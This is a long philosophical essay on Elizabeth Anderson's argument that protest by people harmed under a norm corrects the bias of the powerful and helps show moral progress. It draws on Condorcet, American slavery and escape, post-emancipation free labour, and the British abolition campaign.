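# The protest of affected people as a test of moral progress

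## Judging a change in norms by how it came about

Moral progress is a change for the better in a society's norms or moral judgements. The usual examples are the abolition of slavery, votes for women and the growing acceptance of same-sex relationships. *Vindicating Moral Progress* (2021), on the Blog of the APA (the American Philosophical Association), explains that calling a change progress means that things are better than they were, though they may still be bad. Philosophers have written a good deal about what causes such changes, but how anyone could know that a change was for the better is a separate question. In an influential answer, the American philosopher Elizabeth Anderson argues that a society finds out that its norms are wrong mainly through the complaints, refusals and revolts of the people those norms harm.

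### The circularity problem

John Newton, a deeply religious man, had no scruples about the slave trade while he worked in it. The University of Bath's *Movements must be built from the bottom up* recounts that he came to look back on it with horror only later in life, when the abolitionist movement had begun to challenge the trade seriously. He would presumably have said then that his moral views had improved, but he would have been judging by his later views. If he had foreseen the change when he was young, he might have called it a loss of nerve.

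Whole societies are in the same position. People who call a past change progress judge it by values that the change helped to give them, so their reasoning seems circular. Eliezer Yudkowsky illustrates this in *Whither Moral Progress?* with a random walk. Suppose that a society's values drift a step in an arbitrary direction with each generation. Drift usually carries values further from their starting point over time, so people who judge their ancestors by present values will tend to find the distant past worst and the recent past nearly acceptable. They will see progress in their history even though each change was arbitrary.

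The problem also applies to future changes in norms. Philosophical Disquisitions (2019), a philosophy blog, discusses a challenge from the philosopher Patrick Stokes, who points out that moral concepts come and go. Sexual purity once mattered a great deal, but in rich countries it now matters to few younger people, who see the preference for sexual liberty as progress. Liberty may likewise stop mattering in the next moral revolution, and later generations would then have abandoned the concept by which the present generation judges its norms to be better.

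An obvious remedy is to define a good society first, then count a change as progress when it brings the world nearer to that standard. Fuerstein (2025), in *Moral Progress as Liberal Hegemony*, notes two reasons for unease with this approach. A single best outcome is hard to reconcile with the variety of human societies, and people have often used talk of progress to disparage and coerce societies they thought backward. A third reason, which bears directly on the circle, is that whoever writes the theory of the good society also has the values of a particular time.

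Judging the past by present standards can still be justified. Astronomers judge Ptolemy's system by present-day astronomy, and nobody accuses them of begging the question. They can point out that people made observations, compared predictions with them, and gave up what failed. This history gives us a reason to trust the result. Anderson proposes that norms can have a history of that kind too.

### Looking at the process instead of the result

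Anderson (2023), in *Pragmatism and Moral Progress*, asked how anyone can tell whether a change in norms is progress "without begging the question in favor of our preferred answer". She proposed evaluating the process of change. If a society arrived at its new norms by something like learning or discovery, that is a reason to believe the new norms are better.

She takes the approach from the American pragmatist John Dewey (1859–1952). According to her Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, *Dewey's Moral Philosophy*, Dewey gave up the search for a supreme moral principle and looked for a method of improving the value judgements people already make. He treated a value judgement as a conditional hypothesis: if one acted in this way, certain consequences would follow, and one would value them. Suppose a man likes ice cream but cannot digest lactose. He notices the stomach ache, finds its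 cause, considers pills or a lactose-free brand, tries one, and sees whether he is content with the outcome. He can do this without a theory of the ultimate good, but he must act on his judgement to test it, since argument alone can only make it plausible. He must also hold the result provisionally, because circumstances change and he never learns the consequences of what he did not try.

The man who eats the ice cream gets the stomach ache himself. In a society, one group can make a rule and another can suffer from it, so the people who call the rule satisfactory may be those with the least experience of its effects. A pragmatist about norms therefore has to ask who is judging as well as what happened.

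A norm is a rule or expectation to which people in a society actually hold one another, such as the rule that an enslaved person may not leave the plantation without a pass. An affected party is a person or group whose life a norm shapes, above all one who bears its burdens, as the enslaved person does here. Contention is complaint, claim-making and resistance that interfere with how a norm usually works, as when that person leaves without a pass. An experiment in living is a trial of a norm in practice, judged by how those who live under it fare and respond. Haiti, Jamaica and the United States all ran such experiments when they replaced slavery with different systems of free labour.

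In her 2023 statement, Anderson names two ways of discovering better norms: reducing bias and conducting experiments in living. Contention is primarily a way of reducing bias. She argues that people who can impose norms on others tend to mistake what suits themselves for what is right, and that contention by those subject to the norms corrects this mistake.

### The comparison with a drug trial

Anderson compares a bias-reducing process to a blinded drug trial to explain what such a process can and cannot do. In a blinded trial, some patients take the drug and others take a dummy pill, and neither the patients nor the doctors who assess them know who took which. This keeps hope from biasing the results. Otherwise, a doctor who believes in the drug would be apt to find improvement in the patients who took it, and patients who knew they had taken it would be apt to report feeling better.

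In *Learning From History with Elizabeth Anderson*, a podcast interview from the Prindle Institute for Ethics, Anderson says that moral conclusions people reach with techniques against bias are not "necessarily true", just as a blinded trial can still give the wrong answer. But she says they deserve greater confidence than conclusions reached without such techniques.

A believer in the drug and a sceptic can agree on the design of the trial before either knows the result, so their reason for trusting the result does not depend on liking it. The circularity problem seemed to rule out this kind of agreement about norms. The comparison also makes confidence a matter of degree. To defend the claim that abolition was progress, it is enough to show that the process that led to abolition was less open to wishful thinking than the process that had kept slavery respectable, even if the claim cannot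 be proved from premises a slaveholder would have granted.

It also has a weak point, which is that we can't check the method against an independent measure of which norms are right. Medical researchers can compare blinded and unblinded trials of the same drug to measure how much difference the blinding makes, and they can see whether patients recover. With norms, we can have good grounds for thinking that a process removes some bias and still have little idea how much is left. Fuerstein raises a more basic doubt about a related theory by the philosopher Rahel Jaeggi. He argues that calling a process "learning" may already assume a moral standard, in which case the reasoning is still circular, only at a different point. Whether it is circular depends on which protests and which protesters should count, a dispute that needs separate treatment.

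### Four claims about contention

Writers who connect protest with moral progress can mean quite different things by it. At least four claims are in circulation:

1. Contention causes moral progress.
2. Contention is evidence of moral progress.
3. Without contention, nobody is justified in calling a change progress.
4. A change counts as progress only if it came through contention.

Historians and social scientists are the ones to assess the claim that contention causes progress, and it is the easiest to accept in a modest form. In *Moral Teleology* (2023), Sauer lists social movements and experiments in living among the drivers of moral improvement, alongside technology, new scientific knowledge and the growth of societies. Sauer treats these as things that tend to bring about progress, not as part of what progress means. The claim also allows that contention can make things worse, since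 people have organised, marched and rioted for bad norms too.

Contention could be evidence about a norm without causing the norm to change. Anderson's best example is escape from American slavery. Enslaved people kept escaping to the North, and there was no corresponding stream of free workers going south to be enslaved. That would count heavily against the argument, which slavery's defenders made at length, that enslaved people were happier and better treated than Northern wage workers, even if the escapes had done nothing to hasten abolition. The escapes are directly evidence only about the old norm, but they bear on whether the change was progress because it removed what people were escaping from.

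How directly mass refusal bears on whether a principle is right depends on what one takes morality to be. Anderson is broadly a contractualist. She holds that the principles of right and wrong are those that everyone could will together. On that view, mass refusal is close to direct evidence against a principle, because it shows that not everyone accepts it and that, very likely, not everyone could. Someone who thinks that right and wrong depend on total welfare would read the same refusal as a sign of suffering, and would then want to know how much suffering there was and whether the benefits outweighed it.

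Some arithmetic shows why the evidential claim does not lead to the claim about justification. An observation is evidence for a hypothesis when it is more probable if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. Here that means

P(protest | harmful norm) > P(protest | harmless norm).

Suppose, with invented figures, that where people can complain freely, nine in ten harmful norms draw protest and only one in ten harmless norms does. Protest then multiplies the odds that a norm is harmful by nine, and silence divides them by nine. Now suppose that a regime flogs people for complaining, and that one in ten harmful norms and one in a hundred harmless norms draw protest there. Protest multiplies the odds by ten, but silence multiplies them by 0.90/0.99, or about 0.91, which hardly changes them. So protest can still be strong evidence of harm under such a regime, but an observer who sees none would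 need to look for other signs of whether a norm is harmful.

The third claim is that other signs will never be enough. Tam, in *Why Moral Reasoning is Insufficient for Moral Progress*, reads Anderson as holding that the equal and direct participation of the oppressed in contention is necessary to correct the bias that power produces. The third claim needs a further premise, that no verdict on a norm is justified until that correction has happened. Some of Anderson's formulations are milder. In the abstract of *The Quest for Free Labor* (2014), Anderson writes that bias is "more likely" to be corrected when all affected parties can help to construct and interpret an experiment in living. The drug trial does not support the third claim either. Blinding improves the evidence for a treatment, but people trusted the setting of broken bones without a blinded trial.

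The philosopher Philip Kitcher, whose views *Prospects for pure procedural moral progress* (2023) examines, describes a harder case for the strict version. In what he calls false consciousness, a community reserves some ways of life for one group, and the excluded group agrees that those ways of life are not for them. At the extreme, everyone agrees and nobody complains. If justification always required contention, nobody could justifiably call it progress when such a community opened those ways of life to all, at least until somebody had first objected. Kitcher advises societies to review such restrictions from time to time, even if no one has challenged them.

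The last of the four claims is about what progress is. The same paper has the right distinction for it, adapted from John Rawls's work on justice. A procedure may be guaranteed to produce progress, or it may be more or less likely to produce it. In both cases, whether the outcome is better is a fact independent of the procedure. In "pure procedural" progress, the outcome counts as progress solely because the right procedure produced it. Similarly, in a fair lottery nobody deserves the winning ticket beforehand, and the winner is entitled to the prize because the draw was fair.

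If contention made a change count as progress, as a fair draw makes someone the rightful winner of a prize, there would be no point in investigating whether contention tends to bring progress about. Progress without contention would be impossible by definition, and no historical case could count against the link. The paper does read Kitcher as a proceduralist of this kind, but the procedure he has in mind is an ideal conversation in which all affected people take part, know the facts, and regard one another with sympathy and as equals. A strike or a slave revolt is very different from such a conversation.

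An invented case shows how the claims differ. Two towns each have a rule that tenants may draw water only after the householders have finished, by which time the well is often muddy. In one town the tenants block the well until the council repeals the rule. In the other, where no tenant has ever objected, a doctor traces a run of fevers to the muddy water, and the council repeals the rule after reading her report. Afterwards the tenants in both towns drink clean water and wait their turn like everybody else. Someone can believe that contention caused the progress in the first town, and even that it causes most progress, and still say that the second town made progress too. She accepts the first claim and denies the last, and given the doctor's report she would probably deny the third as well. Although nobody protested in the second town, the council acted on a relevant reason, so the repeal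 cannot be dismissed as a lucky accident, as it might be if a clerk had left the rule out when copying the by-laws.

The doctor in that story learned something about a norm without waiting for a revolt, and the organisers of value surveys hope to do roughly the same. Some researchers now recruit panels to state or compare their values, so that the results can guide a decision or the behaviour of an AI system. One method turns the answers into a "moral graph", a map of which values the participants judged wiser than others. Panel members answer questions rather than stopping work, running away or blocking the well.

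If contention is only a frequent cause of progress, that is no objection to using a panel, which may be another cause. If contention is evidence of progress, the panel's answers may be evidence too, and we have to ask how strong each is and whether the answers would have been different in a town where tenants fear their landlords. If justification requires contention, no number of answers could justify calling the favoured values an advance. The practical question is what a panel or survey can show about a norm when answering demands little of the participants and leaves the norm working as before.

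## Anderson's argument that contention corrects the bias of power

Anderson built her case for contention out of the history of slavery and its abolition. She gave two lectures on it in 2014: the Lindley Lecture at the University of Kansas, on the British campaign, and the Amherst Lecture, on free labour after emancipation. *Moral bias and corrective practices* (2015) deals with the American debate over slavery, and a chapter of 2016, *The Social Epistemology of Morality*, with the reasoning of white abolitionists. Together these works contain an argument with four premises:

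1. People who hold unaccountable power over others tend to mistake what suits themselves for what is right.
2. Argument among the powerful does not remove this bias.
3. Contention by the people whom a norm burdens can reduce it.
4. A change in norms is more likely to be progress if it came about through a reduction in bias.

If the premises are true, contention by affected people is a reason to trust the change it produces, and a stronger reason the more bias it removes.

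Power is unaccountable when those who hold it can make others comply without having to answer to them. A planter's power over field hands was almost entirely unaccountable. An employer whose workers can strike or leave also has power, but has to consider what they think of its use. Anderson draws on Dewey's account of moral psychology. People who can enforce what they want have nobody to contradict them, or at least nobody they need to heed.

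### Condorcet's two timetables

The Marquis de Condorcet (1743–1794), a French mathematician and philosopher, is Anderson's chief example of this bias in a well-meaning person. He published a book against slavery in 1781 and belonged to the main French abolitionist society. According to *Slavery, the French Revolution and Condorcet's Childhood Argument* (Bergès 2026), Condorcet called slavery an absolute evil and thought that nobody owed the slaveholders compensation for losing their slaves. So concern for the planters' fortunes does not explain what he went on to propose.

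Condorcet wanted the law to free people in stages. Children born after it passed would become free at 35, and those under 15 at the time would become free at 40. Everyone older would stay enslaved, but at 50 could choose between remaining with the master and moving to an institution that would feed them. He assumed that people lived to 65, and reckoned that nobody enslaved for life would be left after fifty years. By his figures, though, slavery could last seventy years, because a woman who was 15 when the law passed could bear a child 35 years later, and that child would not be free until 35. Bergès doubts that many people would have lived to see freedom under the scheme, given how early slaves died in Saint-Domingue, the French colony that became Haiti.

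Condorcet was also a very early advocate of votes for women, as Ansart (2023) notes in *One injustice can never become a legitimate reason to commit another*. In the Prindle Institute for Ethics interview, Anderson compares this position with Condorcet's position on slavery. He held that the existing order violated the rights of both women and slaves, but concluded that women should have their rights at once and that slaves should wait for decades. Anderson takes the difference as a sign of bias.

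Condorcet's principles were sound enough, but his expectations about emancipation were flawed. He imagined that people freed all at once would take revenge on the planters or roam the mountains as brigands. He also feared that if the law freed newborn children, masters would beat pregnant women until they miscarried, so he proposed letting the masters keep the children for 35 years. Bergès remarks that Condorcet did not consider freeing the mothers. According to Tam's summary of Anderson's chapter, he even supposed that masters with a record of rape, robbery and murder could teach their slaves to use freedom responsibly.

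Condorcet is a difficult example to use as evidence that power causes bias. He owned no plantation, but French law and custom gave him, as a man, advantages over every woman he knew. If power alone distorted his judgement, he should have been more wrong about women than about slaves. Whether the people he judged could answer him seems to matter more. Olympe de Gouges, a playwright who also wrote against slavery, frequented the same salons as Condorcet and belonged to the same abolitionist society. By contrast, Condorcet addresses the slaves in the preface to his book and tells them he knows they will never read it, so he could be wrong about them for years without hearing so from any of them.

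Bergès suggests schooling as another influence. Condorcet, who had the best education money could buy, thought uneducated people unfit for freedom, while Gouges, who had very little schooling, thought education had given the masters their delusions of superiority. Anderson could accept this as another way privilege misleads, but it shows how hard it is to isolate the effect of power in one man's mistakes.

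### Why shared principles settled so little

White abolitionists in the United States appealed to principles that slaveholders also professed, such as the equality of all people before God and the Golden Rule, which tells people to treat others as they would want to be treated. In a 2015 paper, Anderson argues that these appeals did not settle the dispute, because the two sides disagreed about how the principles applied to slavery.

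The Golden Rule seems to condemn slavery, since no slaveholder wants to be a slave. Slavery's defenders replied that the rule cannot require people to grant whatever they would desire in someone else's position, or a poor man who coveted his rich neighbour's estate would have to give the neighbour the little he had. They concluded that the rule must concern what one could reasonably wish for in the other's position. An abolitionist would say that a slave can reasonably wish for freedom, while a slaveholder would say that a slave can reasonably wish for a firm and kindly master, as a child can for such a parent. The two are then arguing about slavery again, and the rule has not settled their dispute.

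Anderson finds the same weakness in what she calls table-turning, or imagining oneself in another's place. A slaveholder who imagines living in the slave quarters with his own education and habits will hate it, but he can say that slaves are different from him and do not feel it as he would. If he instead imagines having the character he attributes to slaves, he will find himself content, because he has already assumed that contentment is part of that character.

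Many present-day philosophers replace such single tests with reflective equilibrium, in which a person compares general principles with judgements about particular cases and adjusts both until they fit together. Anderson argues that this method did not clearly favour the abolitionists either, because many white abolitionists shared authoritarian, biblical and racist premises with their opponents. Someone might believe that all human beings have equal rights, that Black people cannot govern themselves, and that slavery is permissible. He can resolve the conflict between these beliefs by rejecting slavery, or by deciding that equal rights belong only to people who can govern themselves. Either change satisfies the method, because both remove the conflict.

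In the French debate over slavery, people drew very different conclusions from similar premises. In May 1791 the National Assembly accepted an argument that enslaved people were in a prolonged childhood and should therefore remain under the "family government" of their masters. Condorcet had already used a similar comparison to support freeing them gradually. In 1824 Elizabeth Heyrick, an English abolitionist, granted that slavery degraded people and concluded that it had to end immediately. She compared the gradualists to someone who keeps a sick man gasping in a pest house until he is able to enjoy fresh air.

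Anderson later offered an explanation of why argument about principles so often fails. *A epistemologia da justiça* (Anderson 2024), the Portuguese translation of a 2020 paper, draws on the psychologist Dan Kahan's research into politically motivated reasoning. In the United States, Democrats and Republicans disagree more about whether laws allowing concealed guns raise the murder rate than about whether to allow prayer in public schools. Both sides think murder is bad, which is why they fight over the facts. Anderson infers that people who benefit from an unjust institution seldom need to reject a shared value, because they can more easily spread a false picture of the institution and of the people under it.

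A slaveholder could accept the Golden Rule and the equality of souls and still believe that his slaves were happy and incapable of anything else. The slaves were the people best able to correct him, but slave societies deliberately silenced them. Southern courts, for example, barred Black witnesses from testifying against white defendants. White abolitionists could go on improving their principles without changing the beliefs that protected slavery.

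### What escape showed

The behaviour of enslaved people could challenge those beliefs. The Virginia writer George Fitzhugh and other defenders of slavery argued that slaves lived better than Northern wage workers. They said a master did not turn his slaves out when the price of cotton fell. Debate could not easily refute this, since each side could point to well-fed slaves or hungry mill hands as needed.

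Escapes to the North were a different sort of evidence, because they showed what people who had lived under slavery preferred. Runaways risked whipping and sale, and often left their families behind, to reach a place where they would at best have to work for wages. Their willingness to accept these risks and losses shows that the preference was strong. Anderson observes that free workers, by contrast, did not travel south to ask for masters.

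White labourers could not have become slaves even if they had wanted to, so the fact that they did not go south to do so proves little. Free Black workers are a better comparison, because many Southerners would gladly have enslaved them, and they did not go south in large numbers either. Most enslaved people never ran away, but patrols, distance and small children account for much of this, so the number of escapes is better read as a minimum for the number of people who wanted to leave.

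Anderson also counts smaller acts as refusals of the regime, such as breaking tools, or killing and roasting one of the master's pigs. These are harder to interpret. Slaves may have killed a pig only because they were hungry, though even that would count against the claim that masters fed their slaves well.

Even strong evidence can fail to move someone with a motive to explain it away. In 1851 Samuel Cartwright, a physician in Louisiana, attributed slaves' escapes to a mental illness he named drapetomania. A slaveholder who accepted the diagnosis could go on believing that healthy slaves were content, however many escaped. If contention only supplied information, it would face much the same obstacle as argument.

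### From pity to equal rights

Contention also changed what people thought was wrong with slavery. Tam reports from the 2015 paper that white abolitionists tended to condemn slavery's cruelty and the deprivation it caused, and concluded that white people owed slaves sympathy and protection. Black abolitionists said that this misdescribed the wrong. They argued that slavery denied freedom and dignity to people worthy of both, and that the remedy was full political and legal rights. These views lead to different policies, since a law against flogging would address the cruelty but leave people enslaved.

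Frederick Douglass, who escaped from slavery in Maryland and became the best-known Black abolitionist, gave a reason why pity would not become respect on its own. As a youth he had fought back against Edward Covey, a farmer with a reputation for breaking slaves. In his second autobiography, which Liberty Fund quotes, Douglass called the fight a turning point and concluded from it that human nature "cannot honor a helpless man, although it can pity him".

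Anderson's 2020 paper gives a psychological account that fits this closely. She argues that any creature that suffers can arouse sympathy, but that respect first arises in response to someone who demands, with some authority, an account of how one has treated others. A child first feels it when an adult interrupts a game to tell the child to stop hurting someone. Pamphlets by white authors could make readers feel for slaves by describing their suffering, but could not so easily make readers feel answerable to slaves. For that, Black people had to make the demand in person and be seen to mean it.

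Enslaved people also had to overcome the belief that they were incapable. Those who escaped provided evidence against this belief by planning, travelling and supporting themselves. Black soldiers fought in the wars that helped to end slavery, and Anderson argues that their service undermined the claim that Black people were unfit for freedom. Argument alone is a poor way to counter such beliefs, because saying that people are competent is weaker evidence than their acting competently.

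The courage of Black soldiers is better understood as a rebuttal than as a way of earning freedom. Slavery's defenders had offered a factual excuse for it, and the soldiers' conduct showed that the excuse was false, but Black people had a right to freedom however the soldiers behaved. This part of the argument risks suggesting that people must earn their rights by displaying courage, when nobody asked white men to show that they deserved not to be slaves.

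### A demand the powerful cannot ignore

In the 2015 paper Anderson argues that people in power take complaints from below seriously only once they can no longer count on getting their way. Her illustration is the American civil rights movement. White Southerners who wanted to keep segregation were happy to set aside a table and talk forever, she says, because the talk committed them to nothing. Boycotts, strikes and crowded streets made it impossible to carry on as before, and negotiations followed. (Whether such disruption also won over the wider public is a separate matter, on which there are polls.)

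In rough outline, Anderson argues that a person who can enforce a rule has no need to find out whether others accept it. When they stop complying, the rule no longer gives him what he wants, so he has to look for terms on which they will cooperate. To find those terms, he must learn what they object to and why, information his power had let him do without.

People who are not in power also learn from public refusal. In the 2020 paper, Anderson uses work by the economist Timur Kuran on why regimes that look secure can collapse suddenly. Imagine ten tenants who all privately reject a rule. The boldest will protest whatever the others do, a second will join once one person has protested, a third once two have, and so on. The first protest then leads all ten to protest. If the boldest tenant had also waited for someone else to go first, nobody would have protested, even though all ten still rejected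 the rule. Before the protest, each tenant might have thought the others were content. This matters to a contractualist such as Anderson because she may learn very little from outward compliance about which rules people freely accept.

One objection to Anderson's argument is that people may give in to a demand they can't ignore without changing their moral judgement. An armed robber's victim, for example, complies but learns nothing about justice. Anderson's examples are mixed on this point. In the French Caribbean, the authorities responded to slave resistance by granting Saturday afternoons off and a right to complain formally of abuse. They may have come to see that the abuse was wrong, or they may only have wanted to end the unrest. In the civil rights case, she says that Northern businesses pressed their Southern branches to desegregate partly because the publicity was bad for trade.

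Concessions made for such reasons can still lead to learning later, since people who have to deal with one another on new terms may find their old beliefs hard to maintain. But in Anderson's argument, pressure matters because it gets the powerful to attend to the evidence that protesters supply. The pressure itself is not evidence about the norm, so a movement that applied it without such evidence would not correct anyone's bias. In Anderson (2014), *Interview by Simon Cushing*, she accepts that social movements are not progressive in themselves, and proposes asking whether each one speaks truth to power. That test raises the question of whose protest counts.

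### Free labour as an experiment in living

Reducing bias makes better norms more likely only if the bias was not offsetting another error. For example, self-interest might lead a legislature to overestimate the cost of a reform by five units, while ignorance leads it to underestimate the cost by four. Its estimate would be one unit too high. Removing only the self-interest would leave the estimate four units too low, which is worse. The premise that less bias makes progress more likely therefore holds as a general tendency, and a society still needs some way to check a new norm after adopting it.

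Experiments in living provide the check. Abolition left open what free labour would be, and Anderson's Amherst Lecture examines how Haiti, Jamaica and the United States tried to settle this. Planters, officials and many white abolitionists thought they were testing whether freed people would work steadily for wages without the whip, but freed people had other ideas about what freedom was for.

In Jamaica the first trial began with the British law that took effect in 1834. Griffith-Hughes (2003), in *A Mighty Experiment*, describes how the law replaced slavery with an "apprenticeship" of four to six years, depending on a person's occupation, meant to turn slaves into wage workers. The planters received £6 million in compensation, and salaried magistrates supervised the scheme. *Damon's Case and the Meaning of British Antislavery* reports that most British supporters of emancipation assumed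 slavery had kept people from learning the value of wages. The law also prohibited strikes and go-slows, and magistrates could punish vaguely defined offences such as "indolence".

As an experiment, this was badly designed, because a law that punishes people for responding to a norm suppresses the result, just as forbidding patients in a drug trial to mention side effects would.

The observers also chose a convenient measure of success. When freed people in the former slave societies worked shorter hours and plantation output fell, white commentators took this as proof that they were not ready for freedom. Anderson points out that freed people were using the time to grow food for their own households instead of sugar, recover from injuries and exhaustion, and live with their families. White people who admired the independent farmer as the model of a free man called Black people lazy when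 they became independent farmers. There was little dispute about the hours and harvests, but how people interpreted them depended on who they were. This is why the Amherst Lecture insists that affected people help to interpret an experiment as well as take part in it.

In Haiti, by contrast, enslaved people freed themselves, in the revolution of 1791–1804. Their leaders still tried to keep the big estates running with compulsory labour, and many people left for small plots of their own. Toussaint Louverture, who led the revolution for much of that time, had himself been a slave, but once he governed, he too justified keeping other people on the plantations. So the bias of power is not limited to white rulers or former slaveholders.

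In the United States, freed people sought land and resisted working in gangs under an overseer, while Southern states passed vagrancy laws to push them back into plantation work. In *The Meaning of Freedom in the Age of Emancipation*, Foner (1994) calls freedom a "terrain of struggle" whose definition was never fixed in advance. Anderson sees that struggle as also a form of inquiry, in which refusals and bargains showed which terms of labour people could accept.

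Anderson concludes that in all three countries the participation of freed people produced more freedom than many white abolitionists' own arguments would have. Jamaica gives this some support, since the apprenticeship shows what sympathetic legislators designed without consulting the apprentices. It ended in 1838, two years early for field workers. But freed people contested the terms everywhere, so we can't compare these three societies with one where they didn't. Anderson also says only that contention "partially" corrected racist perceptions. In the American South, white governments later took back much of what freed people had won, so people in power can decline to act on what an experiment has shown.

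### Did argument fail or work slowly?

The most contestable premise is that argument among the powerful leaves their bias in place. Ideas often take generations to spread, and an observer of the American debate in 1850 might have concluded that argument had failed when it was still under way. Anderson herself credits Quakers, evangelicals and Enlightenment writers with starting a new way of thinking in which slavery was a terrible injustice. Most of these people were free and fairly comfortable, and slave revolts did not threaten them.

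The Quakers of Pennsylvania are the best evidence for the power of argument. Many of them owned slaves in the early eighteenth century. John Woolman and Anthony Benezet spent decades trying to persuade them to stop, and in 1776 the Philadelphia Yearly Meeting resolved to disown members who would not free their slaves. The Quakers changed their norms after hearing reasons, even though they had money at stake. But they were unusual in having to answer to a meeting that could expel them, which made them more accountable than a planter was. The meeting also eventually used its authority on members whom argument had not persuaded.

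Southern slaveholders' defence of slavery grew stronger as the debate went on, which suggests that argument was not slowly persuading slaveholders in general. Leading Southerners of the revolutionary period had often called slavery an evil that they could not safely end. By 1837 Senator John C. Calhoun of South Carolina was calling it "a positive good". Over the same decades cotton had made slavery much more profitable. Argument did better in the North, where fewer people depended on slavery and one state after another abolished it. This pattern fits Anderson's view of bias, but it also limits her premise, because it suggests that argument can persuade people who have little to lose.

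The record also does not divide neatly into a period of argument and a period of contention. Enslaved people escaped and rebelled throughout, and Northern readers got many of their facts about slavery from people who had escaped it. Douglass's speeches were both arguments and acts of resistance. Anderson objects to argument among people who do not bear the burden of the norm. Someone in such a debate may still get the answer right, as Heyrick did, but a comfortable audience in 1824 had no reliable way to tell that she was right and the gradualists wrong, and most of them found the gradualists more reasonable.

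If the test is whether slaveholders changed their minds, contention failed, as sermons did. Fifty years of escapes and revolts did not persuade Calhoun's followers, who gave up slavery because they lost a war. Anderson's argument works better as a claim about society as a whole, in which bystanders and later generations judge the norm with more evidence and less at stake.

When people reason from accurate premises, argument has an advantage over disruption, because a good argument is easier to find for a true conclusion than for a false one, while anyone with enough supporters can block a road. This advantage shrinks when one side controls what everyone hears about the facts, as slaveholders largely did in the South. Disruption has a different advantage. People seldom accept serious risks to protest against a burden they do not feel, so a risky protest is evidence that the protesters feel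 the burden, though it does not show whether their demand is just.

All this supports the premise that argument among people who benefit from a norm is an unreliable way to correct their bias, and that it gets less reliable as their stake grows. This premise is milder than the one Anderson sometimes seems to hold, but it is enough for her conclusion, which compares two ways of changing norms and does not require that such argument never works.

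### The complaint about few cases

Anderson draws on more than the end of slavery in the United States, so the objection that she derives a law of history from that one example is partly unfair. Her work also covers Britain (where Tam disputes her reading), the Caribbean and the civil rights movement. In the 2014 interview she adds the change in attitudes to gay people, which she attributes largely to so many of them deciding to come out to relatives and colleagues who already trusted them. The interview also discusses Lewis Powell, a Supreme Court justice who ruled in a case about gay rights and told one of his clerks, who was gay, that he did not know any gay people. While gay people were expected to conceal their sexuality, even a judge with every reason to be well informed could know nothing about the people affected by his vote. Moody-Adams, in *Making Space for Justice*, looks at a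 similar range of movements, from abolition to #MeToo and Black Lives Matter, and also regards them as sources of moral inquiry.

A longer list does not fully meet the objection, because nearly all the movements on it are ones that the people citing them already consider progressive, and most had some success. To learn how often contention leads to progress, one would also need the protests that achieved nothing, the protests that made norms worse, and the improvements that nobody had protested for. The cases are also not fully independent. Anderson says that American feminism grew out of abolitionism, and that British abolitionists invented the petitions, local chapters and publicity campaigns that movements have used ever since. If later movements copied the first one, counting their successes separately partly counts the same success more than once.

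A few well-studied cases can show how something works. Doctors can learn from a handful of patients that a poison damages the liver, and why, without learning how many people in the country have taken it. In the history of slavery, people with power invented convenient facts, arguments about principle left those facts unchallenged, and the conduct of enslaved people contradicted them. This history is good evidence that contention can correct the bias of power, but much weaker evidence for the broader conclusion that Tam finds in Anderson, that moral progress comes largely from the struggles of the oppressed and owes little to the conscience of the powerful.

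The broader conclusion is also hard to reconcile with progress for beings who cannot organise. Many countries have laws against cruelty to animals and against putting small children to work in mines. Adults won these laws because of what they saw and what they thought was right, with no campaigning by animals and little by small children. It would be odd to deny that the laws were progress. Anderson can say that such groups are at greater risk of neglect because they cannot protest, and this seems true. But then contention is only one of several ways to correct the bias of power, and some of those who suffer most from that bias cannot use it.

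## Whether the British abolition campaign fits the argument

Most of the people who campaigned against the British slave trade were free Britons who had never seen a slave ship. They acted on behalf of Africans, much as adults later did for the children in the mines. Yet Anderson treats their campaign as a leading example of progress through contention. If the people harmed played little part in the campaign, either her argument depends less on their participation than it seems to, or the campaign is the wrong example for it.

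### The campaign of 1787 to 1807

British ships had carried around three million enslaved people to the Americas by 1807, according to Cambridge Papers' *The abolition of the slave trade*. In 1787 a small group, mostly Quakers, founded a society in London to end the trade. They did not campaign against slavery itself, expecting it to decline once planters could no longer buy new captives. Thomas Clarkson collected evidence for them, and William Wilberforce led the cause in Parliament.

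HistPhil's *New Works in the Field* (2023) reports that pamphlets, poems, sermons and images spread through Britain within a few years, while local chapters sent Parliament large numbers of petitions. One widely copied print showed the slave ship *Brookes* with 454 people packed into its hold. Christianity Today's *Virtuous Like Us?* reports that hundreds of thousands of women had joined a boycott of slave-grown sugar by 1791.

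The House of Commons passed a measure against the slave trade in 1792, but the Lords blocked it. The French Revolution then made any reform look dangerous, and the campaign lost ground for over a decade. Parliament outlawed the trade in 1807, but slavery continued in the colonies. From 1823 abolitionists asked for better treatment of slaves, and from 1830 they asked for full emancipation. Parliament passed an emancipation Act in 1833.

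Anderson reads the campaign as a case of a society learning morally. In a passage that Tam quotes from the Lindley Lecture, she gives social movements three tasks. They tell the powerful and the public how existing norms fail the less powerful, demonstrate the worth and commitment of the people making the claims, and expose everyone to experiences that stir the conscience. The petitions, the boycott and the eyewitness accounts did this for a public that had given slavery little thought. John Newton, a slave-ship captain who came to regret his trade, went through the same change as the public.

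### Who took part, and what they already knew

Tam agrees that the campaign was a case of moral progress and that the social movement was pivotal, but denies that it was the kind of inquiry Anderson describes. Anderson requires the powerless to take part equally and directly, in a way the powerful cannot ignore. The people who founded the society, signed the petitions and gave up sugar were overwhelmingly white Britons. Slaves in Jamaica could not confront a Liverpool merchant, so others represented them.

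Tam also objects that the campaign had no moral mistake to correct. Much of the public already thought slavery wrong but did nothing about it. Even the trade's defenders in Parliament mostly avoided questions of justice and talked about British prosperity. They rarely argued, as was common in the American South, that Africans were unfit for freedom. Newton is a doubtful example too, because some historians think he had changed his mind before the movement began. In his 1788 pamphlet of repentance, he may only have been saying publicly what he already believed.

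The American historian Christopher Leslie Brown, who has written a book on the origins of the British movement, gives this some support. In *Making Sense of Moral Change*, he says that many people in the eighteenth century were horrified when they learned about the trade and then carried on as before. He compares them to people today, himself included, who see the ethical case against eating meat and eat it anyway.

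But Tam probably overstates how much the public knew. As evidence that Britons had united behind the trade, she quotes Robert Bisset, who wrote in 1805 that no opponent of arbitrary power had "ever questioned the justice of Negro slavery". If Bisset was right, people had not been suppressing a conviction that slavery was unjust. Cambridge Papers gives the example of George Whitefield, an evangelical preacher who owned more than fifty slaves. He deplored the cruelty of American slave-owners but did not believe that slavery itself was wrong.

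Tam also says the public saw the slave trade as a necessary evil. This view combines a moral judgement, that the trade was evil, with a factual claim, that it was necessary. The factual claim was convenient for a country that was growing rich on sugar, and Anderson's argument that contention corrects the bias of power is largely about such claims. Someone who thinks a practice is terrible, but that the nation would be ruined without it, may well have a bias that needs correcting.

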